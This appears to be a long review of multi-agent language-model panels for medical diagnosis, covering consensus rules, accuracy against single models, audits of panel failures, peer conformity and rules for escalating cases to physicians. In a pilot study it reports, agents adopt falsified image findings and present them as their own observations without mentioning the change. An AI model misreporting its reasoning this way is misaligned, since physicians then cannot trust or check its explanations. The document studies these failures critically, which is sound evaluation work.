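Suppose that three agents rank diagnoses A, B and C, with 1 as the most likely:

| Diagnosis | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
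| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The average rank sum is 6, so S = (4 − 6)² + (6 − 6)² + (8 − 6)² = 8. That gives W = 12 × 8 / (9 × 24) = 96/216, or about 0.44.

A Kendall's W of 0.44 is weak agreement for such a small panel. Three agents that ranked the diagnoses at random would reach 0.44 or more about 36% of the time. Larger panels with longer lists rarely produce a high W by chance.

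Even then, W measures agreement, not correctness, because it is calculated only from the agents' rankings. W is 1 if all three agents rank the diagnoses in the order A, B, C, even if the patient has C.

W can also be high when the agents disagree about the leading diagnosis. For example, seven agents might rank seven diagnoses, with four putting A first and B second, three putting B first and A second, and all giving the other five the same ranks. W would be 0.98, even though the agents are split on the most likely diagnosis. For a physician, that split may be the most important part of the discussion.

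*Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses W to decide when a cancer panel has finished. Its seven agents, including an oncologist, a nurse and a patient advocate, rank treatments, from surgery to watchful waiting, rather than diagnoses. If W is 0.7 or lower, the system asks the agents whose views differ most from the group's to reconsider, for up to three rounds. This puts pressure on dissenters even if they are right. Training adds to the pressure by rewarding the system when W rises, as well as for stable opinions and clinical quality.

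To choose a treatment, the system adds up the agents' scores, weighting each by the agent's stated confidence and the number of concerns it lists. For an agent with z concerns, the second weight is 1 / (1 + ln(1 + z)), so listing two concerns cuts its influence by just over half. An agent that spots two serious risks would therefore count for less than one that spots none.

Han and colleagues report an average accuracy of 87.5% on five sets of medical questions, compared with 84.5% when simple voting replaced the W-based method. The average W was 0.82. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The failure analysis gives a total of 4,017 cases, but the five sets contain 5,017. The reported 87.5% approval of the consensus process among twelve expert reviewers would equal 10.5 people.

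### Whether the combined report is better than one opinion

Bokov and colleagues adapted the procedure from exam questions to open-ended second opinions and measured quality before and after the agents combined their views. From the second vote onwards, the roles in their system see the previous round's reviews. When voting ends, a final agent reads the case, all the first opinions, the reviews and the last report, and writes the text that a physician would receive. The roles do not vote on that text, so even a unanimous vote does not cover its wording.

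The 300 cases were published between 2015 and 2023. Six physicians scored the panels' outputs for 110 of them on eight criteria, from 0 (not met) to 3 (fully met). The researchers used these scores to tune the instructions of a scoring model, GPT-OSS-120B, which then scored the outputs for the other 190. On those cases, each of eight models had run a complete panel by itself, from choosing the roles to writing the final opinion. Each model produced one version in free text and another under fixed headings.

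The table gives average scores across the eight models for the version with fixed headings. The scores before discussion cover only the main role, which the model had picked as most relevant to the case. The scoring model rated that role's reasoning and clinical opinion separately, and some criteria applied to only one of them.

| Criterion | Main role's reasoning | Main role's opinion | Final report |
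|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the facts of the case | 1.74 | 2.02 | 2.39 |
| Identifying the most important problems | 2.62 | 2.31 | 2.83 |
| Use of the available data | 2.52 | – | 2.64 |
| Coherent reasoning | 2.52 | 2.46 | 2.82 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.74 | – | 2.77 |
| Clinical conclusion | – | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| Plan for tests and treatment | 2.71 | – | 2.74 |
| Safety | 1.90 | 2.02 | 2.13 |

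The final report scored higher on every criterion, but the gains varied widely. It was more faithful to the facts, more coherent and better at identifying the main problems. The differential diagnosis hardly improved, and the clinical conclusion improved by only 0.11 points from a low starting score. Combining the opinions seems to have improved the document more than the diagnosis.

Even the improvement in the document may not come from discussion, because the experiment compared one role's opinion with the output of nearly five roles, on average, after one or more rounds of review. A full run used about 133,000 tokens per case with fixed headings and 107,000 in free text, and the experiment did not include a single agent with the same amount of computation.

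The choice of model made a larger difference than the format. With fixed headings, final reports by GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 2.77 and those by Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 2.20. Switching between free text and fixed headings changed no model's average by more than 0.07.

All these results depend on the scoring model. After tuning, its scores still differed from the physicians' by an average of 0.78 points out of 3. It was least reliable on the clinical conclusion, the criterion that matters most to a diagnosing physician and that includes agreement with the published diagnosis. The average error there was 1.67, although this figure includes some penalties as well as differences in score. Giving every conclusion a score of 1.5 would never produce a difference of more than 1.5.

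GPT-OSS-120B also scored reports from its own panel, which ranked second among the eight. Another problem is that the cases were public and the agents received the case titles before writing their first opinions, so some models may have reproduced a diagnosis from their training data instead of working it out.

Reports that took more rounds did not score higher. The average score was 2.53 for reports that took one round, 2.42 for two and 2.44 for three or more. This is partly because the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, was also the quickest to agree, with its roles unanimous at the first vote in about 80% of cases. The roles run by Qwen3.5-27B all voted no in the first round of all 380 of its runs, yet about 98% of those runs ended in consensus. The scoring model did not rate cases that needed more rounds as more complex. A "no" in the first round therefore reflects a model's voting habits more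 than the difficulty of the case, and a physician would need to know those habits to interpret it.

In runs that went to a second round, 83% of the roles that had voted no changed to yes, while only 7% of those that had voted yes changed to no. The revised report may have answered the objections, or the roles may simply have given in. The vote counts do not show which happened.

### An escalation rule with almost nothing to escalate

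*A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures showing how much a rule can miss if it escalates cases only when agents disagree. Its panel of agents predicted which patients would have a stroke, brain haemorrhage, paraplegia or coma after emergency surgery for a tear in the aorta. Although the agents were forecasting rather than diagnosing, they had to combine separate opinions in a similar way.

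Three agents, acting as a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a neurologist, each estimated the probability of a complication and explained their reasoning. A supervisor agent continued the discussion until the three estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other or 17 rounds had passed, and then reported the average. Only 13% of patients in the main group had a complication, so most estimates should be low, which makes the agreement rule easier to meet. One agent could put the risk at 2% and another at 12%, six times as high, and the panel would still count as agreeing.

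The best version of the panel used GPT-5 and received summary statistics from 533 earlier patients. It failed to reach consensus on 2 of 230 patients. With a cut-off chosen to give the best balance on these same patients, it missed 6 of the 30 who had complications and raised false alarms for 26 of the 200 who did not.

If a physician saw only the two cases without consensus, 30 errors would remain among the other 228 cases (13%), even if the panel was wrong about both. A false alarm is not quite the same as a wrong diagnosis, since a patient at high risk may still recover well. But at least four of the six missed complications would also have gone unreviewed.

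The discussion had no clear effect on accuracy either. The panel scored 0.842 and a single surgeon agent with the same statistics scored 0.813 on a measure of how well predictions separate patients with and without complications, where 0.5 is chance. The difference was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues then tested the panel on 120 new patients, 19 of whom had complications. The GPT-5 agents reached consensus on every patient, so a rule based on disagreement would have sent no cases to a physician.

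## Whether discussion helps, and how agents agree on a wrong diagnosis

A panel's extra calls to the model can raise accuracy even without discussion, so a fair test compares the panel with one stronger model, or with self-consistency using a similar amount of computation. Bokov and colleagues cite tests outside medicine which suggest that debate's lead over a single answer is much larger than its lead over self-consistency when the latter uses as much computation as the debate. Medical studies rarely match the amount of computation. The studies in this section tested software on exam questions, medical images, written records or simulated patients, and no physician used the results to diagnose anyone.

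### Panels against cheaper methods

*MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares panels with self-consistency on 862 hard medical questions. The table gives average accuracy for four OpenAI models.

| Model | One step-by-step answer | Self-consistency | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
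| o1-mini | 28.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| o3-mini | 33.0% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

With three of the four models, neither panel beat a single step-by-step answer. MDAgents gained about two points with o3-mini, but a method in which one model takes on several personas reached 34.5%, so even this gain may have little to do with using separate agents.

Shao and colleagues are more favourable, arguing that panels and reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) complement each other because MDAgents raised o3-mini's accuracy from 27.8% to 35.1%. However, the 27.8% comes from asking o3-mini for an answer directly, and asking it to reason step by step accounts for about five of the seven points gained.

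The choice of questions also favours any method that moves a model away from its first answer. Shao and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of their models had answered correctly. On those with three options, random guessing would get a third right, but GPT-4o got only 8.8% when it answered directly. MDAgents raised that to 20.7%, still well below chance.

Switching to a better model was a cheaper way to improve accuracy than adding agents. Methods that added agents to GPT-4o scored 25% to 30%, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as o3-mini, which scored 27.8% alone. These models date from early 2025, and current ones are far more accurate.

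Panels look somewhat better on hospital records. Lu and colleagues compared MedAgents with self-consistency based on ten answers. MedAgents had the higher F1 with Llama-3.1-70B (82.8 against 78.9) and with Gemma-3-27B (85.3 against 81.0). With Llama, though, it scored lower than the plain majority vote. With GPT-OSS-20B, self-consistency scored 76.4, a single agent 75.8 and the majority vote 74.0.

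It is unclear which models gain most from working in a group. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) reports that its multi-agent system improved results with all four models it tested, most of all with the weakest. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) suggests instead that capable models may make better use of complex workflows, while weaker ones do better with simple prompts. Both studies tested whole systems, so neither isolates the effect of discussion.

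Strong models may gain less from discussion. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, specialist agents running on the large model DeepSeek-R1 changed their diagnosis during discussion in 7.3%, 8.1% and 22.0% of cases on the three datasets. They did so less often than agents running on the small Llama model, and on two of the datasets they also corrected fewer wrong diagnoses.

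Giving agents tools also takes a lot more computation. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, tested agent systems that plan their work, browse the web and run code, but do not debate. One of these systems, OpenManus, runs on Llama-4. In cases that required questioning a simulated patient, Llama-4 alone reached the right diagnosis 51.4% of the time and OpenManus 48.1%. A medical prompt and encouragement to use tools raised OpenManus's accuracy to 60.3%, but its lead over Llama-4 was not statistically significant. OpenManus used 168,957 tokens per case, compared with 14,576 for Llama-4 alone, and took 69 seconds instead of 32.

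On the 862 hard questions, OpenManus scored 30.3%, significantly better than Llama-4's 23.2%. GPT-4.1 alone scored 28.8% with about a hundredth of OpenManus's tokens.

### What better questioning adds

Some multi-agent systems gain accuracy by collecting more information. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes one that, like MAI-DxO, has to ask for most of the facts. A simulated patient states the main complaint and then answers up to 20 questions using only the written case description, replying "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. After each reply, the system lists three possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, and stops early if one reaches 95%.

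Sanghvi and colleagues tested the system on 4,421 cases with GPT-4o. In the basic version, one agent asked the questions and another made the diagnosis, and the average accuracy was 47.1%. The full system reached 57.4%. When GPT-4o received the complete description at the start, it scored 66.8%. MeDxAgent therefore recovered just over half of the accuracy lost by starting with incomplete information:

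(57.4 − 47.1) / (66.8 − 47.1) = 10.3 / 19.7 = 52.3%

Two instructions, to ask for age and sex first and to keep track of how many questions remain, provided 4.6 of the 10.3 points. Another change let the questioning agent see the current list of diagnoses so that it could ask about findings that would distinguish them. This raised accuracy to 52.8% when it started at the tenth question but lowered it to 34.7% when it started at the second, probably because of anchoring (staying too close to the first opinion). An agent that rewrote the conversation as a clinical summary then added 2.1 points.

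The part of MeDxAgent that most resembles a panel is a group of ten physician agents, nine of them specialists. Each suggested diagnoses, and another agent chose among the suggestions without any debate. Adding this group alone lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.1%. Several specialists made the same prediction, which inflated the system's confidence and ended the questioning too early. The group did help in the full system, where removing it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

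Debate only lets agents reinterpret the findings they already have, whereas a good question brings in a new one. A panel that reads a finished record can benefit from questioning only if it can send questions back to the physician. For the boy with the breast lump, asking for the missing hormone results might have helped more than another round of voting.

The gains were smaller with other models. Average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.8% with Grok-4.1 and from 51.5% to 54.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 988 published case reports in the collection, both models scored more than five points lower with MeDxAgent than with the basic version. The comparison also did not equalize the amount of computing used.

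Dividing the work among agents can even reduce the amount of computation. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026) compared one agent that handled a whole batch of clinical tasks, such as finding data and calculating doses, with a system that gave each task to a separate agent. With 80 tasks in a batch, the single agent got 16.6% right and the separate agents got 65.3% right. The separate agents also used up to 65 times fewer tokens. They did not discuss the tasks with each other, so this result is not evidence for or against debate.

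### An audit of 14,400 panel runs

Accuracy scores show whether a panel did better than a single model, but not what happened in the discussion. MedAgentAudit, by Zhu and colleagues, examines the discussions of six systems, including MedAgents and MDAgents, across six datasets. Three of the datasets contain text questions and three contain questions about medical images.

Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs of panel discussions to build a list of typical failures. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts sorted the labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently checked another 360 logs and found no failure outside the ten types. Their agreement was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

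An auditor agent running on Gemini-3-Flash then looked for these failures in 14,400 new runs, without interfering in them. Each of the six systems answered 600 questions once with each of four models. Within a run, all the agents used the same model.

Six clinical experts checked 400 of the auditor's decisions, half of which flagged a failure. Three experts judged each decision by majority vote. The auditor missed only six failures, but the experts rejected 48 of its 200 flags. It did worst on failures that call for clinical judgement, such as missing specialist reasoning, where the experts upheld only 12 of 20 flags (F1 0.750). The reported rates of the common failures are therefore probably too high. The auditor also ran on the same model as some of the panels it was checking.

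Zhu and colleagues also had each model answer the same questions alone, giving one short answer to each. In 144 comparisons between a panel and a single model, the panel scored higher in 57, the same in 17 and lower in 70. The single models averaged 73.7%, and the six systems averaged between 70.2% and 74.3%. Most comparisons used only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

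The panels scored higher than the single models in 13 comparisons on the hardest text questions and lower in six. On US licensing questions, which the single models mostly answered correctly, the panels scored higher in six comparisons and lower in 16. GPT-5.2 lost between five and ten points under every system on questions about research abstracts. The panels used much more computing than the single models, so these results give little reason to expect a clear lead for panels when both use the same amount.

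The table lists the main failures and the share of runs in which the auditor found each at least once.

| Failure | What happens | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated first views | An agent restates an earlier conclusion without adding or checking anything | 98.42% |
| Inactive specialist reasoning | An agent's answer lacks the knowledge or focus of its specialty | 42.73% |
| Authority bias | The system trusts an opinion because of the agent's role or style, without checking the evidence | 28.76% |
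| Self-contradiction | The system changes its judgement between rounds without new information | 18.53% of runs with rounds to compare |
| Misread findings | An agent reports something that the case does not show | 16.63% |
| Suppressed minority | An agent has the right answer, but a wrong majority prevails | 5.11% |

The share of runs with repetition is so high partly because a single instance is enough for a run to count. Across individual checks, the rate was 86.89%. Repetition is harmless if the first view was right, but it means agreement in a later round adds little evidence.

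Repetition can keep a mistake from being corrected. One question was whether a study supported using ultrasound to guide a procedure. Ultrasound had helped 52 patients who lacked a visible sign in a neck vein but made no difference in the other 188, so the right answer was "maybe". In the first discussion, the agents treated the result for the 52 as the answer to the whole question, and a radiology agent kept repeating it. In another case, a reviewing agent gave a useful second opinion by pointing out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced breathing tubes.

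Failures of specialist reasoning support the doubts about role prompts. An internal medicine agent described a tissue specimen as "reddish" and "moist" but did not assess it for bleeding. MedAgents called in a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon for a slide of cervical cells, but no pathologist.

Authority bias can lead a panel to side with one agent against the majority, and minority suppression can lead it to do the reverse. In one case, two specialists kept answer A for a pelvic CT scan, but the system chose B because the radiology agent had chosen it. In another, a radiology agent correctly saw enlarged fluid spaces in the brain, but the system sided with two other agents that read them as normal. Following the radiology agent would have helped in the second case, but neither an agent's role nor the number of votes can replace a fresh look at the scan.

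The rate of authority bias rose from 35.30% the first time a system combined the opinions to 68.75% the third time. This does not prove that long discussions cause the bias, because panels that agree early never reach a third round. The 5.11% for suppressed minorities is a share of all audited runs, including those in which no minority had the right answer, so the rate among runs with a correct minority must be higher.

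### From a misread label to a unanimous answer

One of the audited cases shows how a panel can move from a right answer to a wrong one. The question was about a photograph of a tissue specimen and offered answers A and B. An agent correctly chose A, but it mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the picture as a view of an operation.

The first vote would not have revealed the mistake, because the answer was right. During the discussion, the other agents built on the description of an operation, and the panel finally chose B unanimously. A physician who received only the final vote would have seen full agreement, and one who read the discussion would have found a consistent account of an operation that the photograph did not show.

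Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing every stated finding with the original material before reading the conclusions. If a finding is false, they suggest correcting it and rerunning the panel, because further discussion would start from the same false premise.

An agent's explanation may not reveal that it has changed its reading. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, had agents assess images and then gave them false claims about what the images showed. One agent first wrote that both halves of a patient's diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After reading a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it reported that the dome shape was gone and the lungs were overexpanded, as if it had seen this itself.

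The study looked at agents that followed a false claim and gave a wrong answer, in 11 combinations of model and test condition. In ten combinations, no agent mentioned the conflict, and in the eleventh, two of 13 agents did. A physician reading the final explanation usually couldn't have told that the agent had earlier seen the image differently.

### How readily agents copy their peers

In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) measured copying directly. They asked an agent the same question twice, once alone and once after showing it the answers of two other agents, which were scripted to give the same wrong answer. They counted a case as copying only if the agent gave that wrong answer after seeing it and had given a different one alone.

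On 40 exam questions, the agent copied its peers' wrong answer 15 times (38%), and in 12 of those cases its own answer had been right. The peers gave no reasons, so their agreement was enough to change its answer. A single peer with an arbitrary wrong answer had no effect in 20 cases. In a separate test on 100 cases, the agent adopted a wrong answer 42% of the time when it was stated confidently and 14% of the time when it was hedged.

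Copying was more common with chest X-rays. The researchers asked the agent whether a support device (such as a tube or a pacemaker) was present in 150 films that all showed one. Alone, the agent was right on 143. After two peers introduced as senior radiologists gave the wrong answer, it switched to that answer on 85 of the 143 (59%). A wrong message from an automated screening system, with no peers, misled it on only one of the 150 films. In other tests with exam questions and a different set of X-rays, such messages misled the agent much more often.

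All these agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite, so stronger models may be better at resisting wrong peers. The experiments also show how an agent reacts to two wrong peers, but not how often a real panel contains them. When all the agents share a model and two are wrong, the third would often have been wrong anyway. Copying does the most harm on a panel of different models, where the third agent may be the only one with the right answer.

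This weakens one of the main reasons for combining models from different developers, since a dissenting diagnosis doesn't help the panel if the model drops it after two votes against it. Conformity may also help explain why, in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, unanimous answers became less accurate after consultation.

### Which remedies work

Telling agents to be critical reduces copying more than any other remedy measured. On 120 hard exam questions, the agent tested by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues adopted its peers' wrong answer 64% of the time. The rate fell to 12% when the instructions described the discussion as a critical review, but only to 37% when they warned that peers might be wrong. Critical review also lowered the rate on a second set of exam questions (from 74% to 28%) and on questions about X-ray reports (from 72% to 37%).

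In these tests the peers were always wrong, so resisting them was always the right choice. A more critical agent may also reject valid corrections, and the experiment did not measure how often that happens. A panel can lose accuracy this way even if its members copy each other less.

A dissenting role, or critic, makes one agent responsible for objecting. Critics had mixed results in the tests by Lu and colleagues. A critic that only reads the other agents' text can challenge their reasoning, but it cannot detect that something they called a clamp is really a label.

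Debate seems to help more when the critic goes back to the evidence. In *Dialectic-Med* (2026), an opponent agent challenges a diagnosis by testing which parts of the image it depends on. In one comparison, a single agent scored 60.50%, text-only debate scored 63.15%, and the full system, which adds the image checks, scored 72.46%. The result applies to images and to a small model. None of these studies measured the effect of having an agent check every quoted symptom and test result against the patient's written record.

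Copying can also be detected afterwards. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues used a "referee" agent that asks an agent the question again without showing it the discussion. If the agent sided with its peers before but gives a different answer alone, the referee flags the original answer as copied. On one set of 35 X-rays, 88% of the referee's flags were correct, and it caught 79% of the copying. It also flagged 13% of the cases without copying.

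Results were weaker on a larger set of 417 X-ray cases, where 48% of the flags were correct and the referee caught 64% of the copying. These figures are uncertain because about half of the individual outcomes changed when the researchers repeated the experiment. They trace the changes to a software fault in how they had marked the images.

On exam questions, a second agent that only read the discussion found 93% of the copying, and all its flags were correct. On the 35 X-rays, it did no better than a rule that flagged every agreement, because it never saw the images.

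If a panel collects first opinions separately, the referee can compare each agent's first and last answers to see which agents moved towards the majority, without another call to the model. The comparison does not show whether an agent moved because of a good argument, so someone still has to read the reason for the change and check it against the case.

Keeping minority reports is the least tested remedy. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the vote counts, the dissenting arguments, the changes between rounds and any remaining contradictions, but they did not test whether this improves diagnosis. MDTRoom also displays disagreements, but the study of it did not measure accuracy. A proper test would have to count how often a minority report leads physicians to correct a wrong majority answer and how often it leads them to abandon a right one.

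## Which cases are passed to the physician

A physician has no time to read every panel discussion, so a system that escalates must choose which cases to pass on. It gives each answer a warning score, ranks the cases by that score and sends the top ones to the physician. The score can be as simple as the number of agents that disagree with the majority. A score works if wrong answers tend to rank above right ones. Researchers have mostly tested such scores on multiple-choice exam questions, and no physician received the escalated cases in these tests.

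### How to judge a warning score

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Escalating more cases lowers coverage and, if wrong answers tend to get higher warning scores, lowers selective risk. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the whole ranking as the chance that a wrong answer has a higher warning score than a right one, with ties counting as half.

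Suppose that a panel of three agents answers 100 cases and gets 20 of them wrong:

| | All three agree | Split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 |

If the system escalates every split case, it answers the other 78 itself, so its coverage is 78%. Ten of those answers are wrong, which makes the selective risk 12.8%, compared with an error rate of 20% without escalation.

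The AUROC compares each of the 20 wrong answers with each of the 80 right ones, which gives 1,600 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher warning score in 10 × 68 = 680 pairs. The two scores tie in 10 × 68 + 10 × 12 = 800 pairs, which count as half, or 400. The AUROC is therefore (680 + 400) / 1,600 = 67.5%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a ranking unrelated to correctness scores 50%.

### What one consultation does to the votes

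Nguyen and colleagues adapted the *MedAgents* procedure to compare the agents' votes before and after a single consultation round. Three specialist agents analyse the question separately and vote, then vote again after reading a coordinator's short report on their analyses. The procedure takes nine calls to the model, including one for the final answer. Every question goes through exactly one round, so the agents can still disagree at the end.

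They ran this procedure with three open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on 1,272 US licensing questions from MedQA-USMLE and 2,000 Vietnamese questions from VM14K. The table gives the results for the US questions.

| Model | Unanimous votes, before → after | Accuracy when unanimous, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 69.2 → 54.3 |
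| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 67.8 → 57.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 66.9 → 57.2 |

On the Vietnamese questions, the AUROC fell from 62–65 to 54–56. Across both sets, all the agents agreed on a wrong answer for 5–19% of questions before consultation and 8–30% afterwards.

On the US questions, a unanimous final vote was less reliable when the agents had first disagreed. The final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time when they had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had split two to one and then converged. A physician who sees only the final vote cannot tell these cases apart.

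The signal weakens because dissenting agents adopt the majority's answer almost regardless of whether their own is right. A lone dissenter with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases, while a dissenter with a wrong answer switched to the majority's in 63% to 78%. When exactly one agent had the right answer at the start, the panel's final answer was wrong 65% to 78% of the time.

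Nguyen and colleagues then simulated the second vote under different rules. If right and wrong dissenters switched equally often, the AUROC fell to between 54 and 57, much as it had in the experiment. If only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed between 61 and 68, even though the agents became unanimous about as often. Convergence would therefore do little harm if the agents with the right answer kept it.

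Mixing models helped only until the agents consulted each other. Before consultation, a panel of three different models was unanimous on fewer of the Vietnamese questions than three copies of Qwen3-32B (39.6% against 72.3%), but its unanimous answers were more accurate (86.3% against 79.8%). After consultation, that accuracy fell to 73.5%, almost the same as for the three copies. The AUROC also fell, from 63.3 to 55.3, when the agents read each other's full analyses instead of the coordinator's report.

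Consultation did not make up for this with better answers either. On the US questions, self-consistency with five answers beat the nine-call panel by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, though the smallest gap could be due to chance. On the Vietnamese questions, the two were about equally accurate. The panel used 1.4 to 2.1 times as many tokens as self-consistency. Self-consistency ran with a setting that makes a model's answers vary more, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of consultation. The comparison of votes before and after consultation does not have this problem.

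All the questions had four options, which makes agreement easy to count but also makes agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer by chance. In ordinary diagnosis, the agents could name hundreds of diseases, so early agreement might be stronger evidence that the answer is right. The models were also small by current standards, and agents saw only about the first 500 characters of their own earlier analysis.

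### The difference over 1,000 cases

With Qwen3-32B on the US questions, the panel's final answer was wrong 16.7% of the time, or in 167 of 1,000 cases. If a physician reviews 200 of those cases, the system answers the other 800 itself, which is 80% coverage. At that coverage, Nguyen and colleagues report a selective risk (the error rate among the cases the system answers) of 10.2% when the first votes determine the ranking and 15.5% when the final votes do. The system would therefore release about 82 errors using the first votes and 124 using the final votes.

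| How the system picks 200 cases | Wrong answers released | Wrong answers sent to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 134 | 33 |
| By the final votes | 124 | 43 |
| By the first votes | 82 | 85 |

Ranking cases by the agents' final votes is barely better than picking them at random. After consultation, the agents disagree on only 32 of the 1,000 cases, so the system has to fill the other 168 places on the physician's list of 200 at random from the cases with a unanimous vote. Before consultation, they disagree on 188 cases, which nearly fills the list.

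The system can also make fewer calls by consulting only when the first votes differ. This came within 0.4 points of the full procedure's accuracy and used an average of 4.5 to 7 calls per question instead of nine. On the US questions, agreement among five self-consistency answers was an even better signal of which panel answers might be wrong, with an AUROC of 70 to 77.

Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty barely helped. The MDAgents complexity rating, which determines whether that system convenes a panel, had an AUROC of 48 to 53.

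### When the agents agree from the start

The 82 errors that remain in the best row of the table come from cases on which all three agents agreed before consulting each other, so counting votes cannot find them. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tried to find such errors with ProbeGuard, an abstention rule that decides when a system should withhold its answer and refer the question to a clinician.

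The tested system asks one model for eight answers at a time. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds, stopping as soon as all eight agree. Later agreement was much less reliable. When Qwen3-8B answered US licensing questions, 13.4% of answers were wrong when all eight agreed in the first round and 58.2% when the process ended in the fourth.

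ProbeGuard computes a warning score from this voting history, using how early the answers converged, how often the leading answer changed, how long a minority view lasted and whether new searches kept finding the same documents. On the US questions the score had an AUROC of 69.6, compared with 51.2 for agreement at the end. But agreement in the first round had an AUROC of 67.7 by itself, so the rest of the history added only about two points.

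When all eight answers agree at once, there is no history to examine, so ProbeGuard examines the reasons behind them. It first checks whether the eight explanations support each other, assuming that a model with real knowledge gives the same reason each time. Then it searches for evidence against the answer and queries the model again with that evidence included.

With Qwen3-8B, the opposing evidence overturned only 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The evidence itself seems to have caused these changes, since an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers to US questions. Challenging an answer with evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question on the US set.

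ProbeGuard then sets a threshold using questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, it counts the questions the system would answer (n) and the errors among them (E), and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the chosen limit, α:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ E)

If the limit is 15% and the system makes 7 errors on 100 questions, p is about 1%, which is good evidence that the true error rate is below the limit. With 10 errors, p is about 10%, which is much weaker evidence, even though the observed rate is still below 15%. Because ProbeGuard tests several thresholds, it makes the test stricter, then keeps the passing threshold with the highest coverage.

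With a 15% limit on the error rate, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous US questions and sent the rest to a clinician. It got 9.0% of its answers wrong, about a third less than the 13.4% error rate from answering every unanimous question, which was already under the limit. With more questions for setting the threshold, ProbeGuard could also meet a 10% limit, but it then answered only 21.9% of the unanimous questions.

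The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold. When Wang and colleagues pooled two sets of exam questions, no threshold passed at any limit they tried. A hospital would need to set the threshold using confirmed diagnoses from its own patients, and to repeat this as its patients changed.

### Sending a list of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction produces a list of answers that are still plausible instead of a single warning score. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to debates between three models from different developers. The method has four steps:

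1. After the debate, each agent gives a probability to every answer option, and the system averages them.
2. For past cases with known answers, the system looks up the average probability that the panel gave to the right answer.
3. It chooses a cut-off that the right answer reached in about 95% of those cases. With 409 past cases, it sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 390th.
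4. For a new case, it lists every option that reaches the cut-off. If the list has one entry, the system answers. If it has several, a human receives the list, and if it is empty, a human reviews the whole case.

If new cases resemble the old ones, the list contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. Papers on conformal prediction call this figure "coverage", which is different from the share of cases that a system answers itself. The guarantee applies to all lists together, so lists with only one entry can be wrong more than 5% of the time.

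On health questions with ten options, the cut-off after the last round was 0.8%. An option the panel gave a 1% chance therefore stayed on the list, and the average list had about four entries. The agents were unanimous on 402 of the 409 test questions and wrong on 67 of those. The lists had several entries for 59 of the 67 wrong answers, but also for 232 of the 335 right ones.

A physician would receive 291 of the 402 unanimous cases, and the system would answer the other 111 and get eight wrong. Its error rate would fall from 16.7% to 7.2%. But 291 cases picked at random would have included about 49 of the 67 errors, so the method caught only about ten more than chance.

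A much simpler rule, escalating whenever the leading answer's average probability was below 95%, did about as well as the conformal lists. Over eight subjects, from law to physics, the conformal lists flagged 81.9% of wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of right ones, while the simpler rule flagged 79.4% and 26.8%. The advantage of the conformal method is that its list shows a physician what else to consider. To use it for open-ended diagnosis, designers would first need a way to generate the options.

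Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, propose deciding after each round of debate whether to act or defer. Their system finds similar past debates and uses them to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the current answer is right. It acts only if that estimate is above a chosen threshold.

### Weighing the most dangerous miss

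The rules described so far treat all errors alike, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a pulled muscle. *When Agreement Becomes Unsafe*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a controller that takes harm into account. It uses one table showing which diseases each agent has confused with which in the past, and another showing how harmful each mistake would be.

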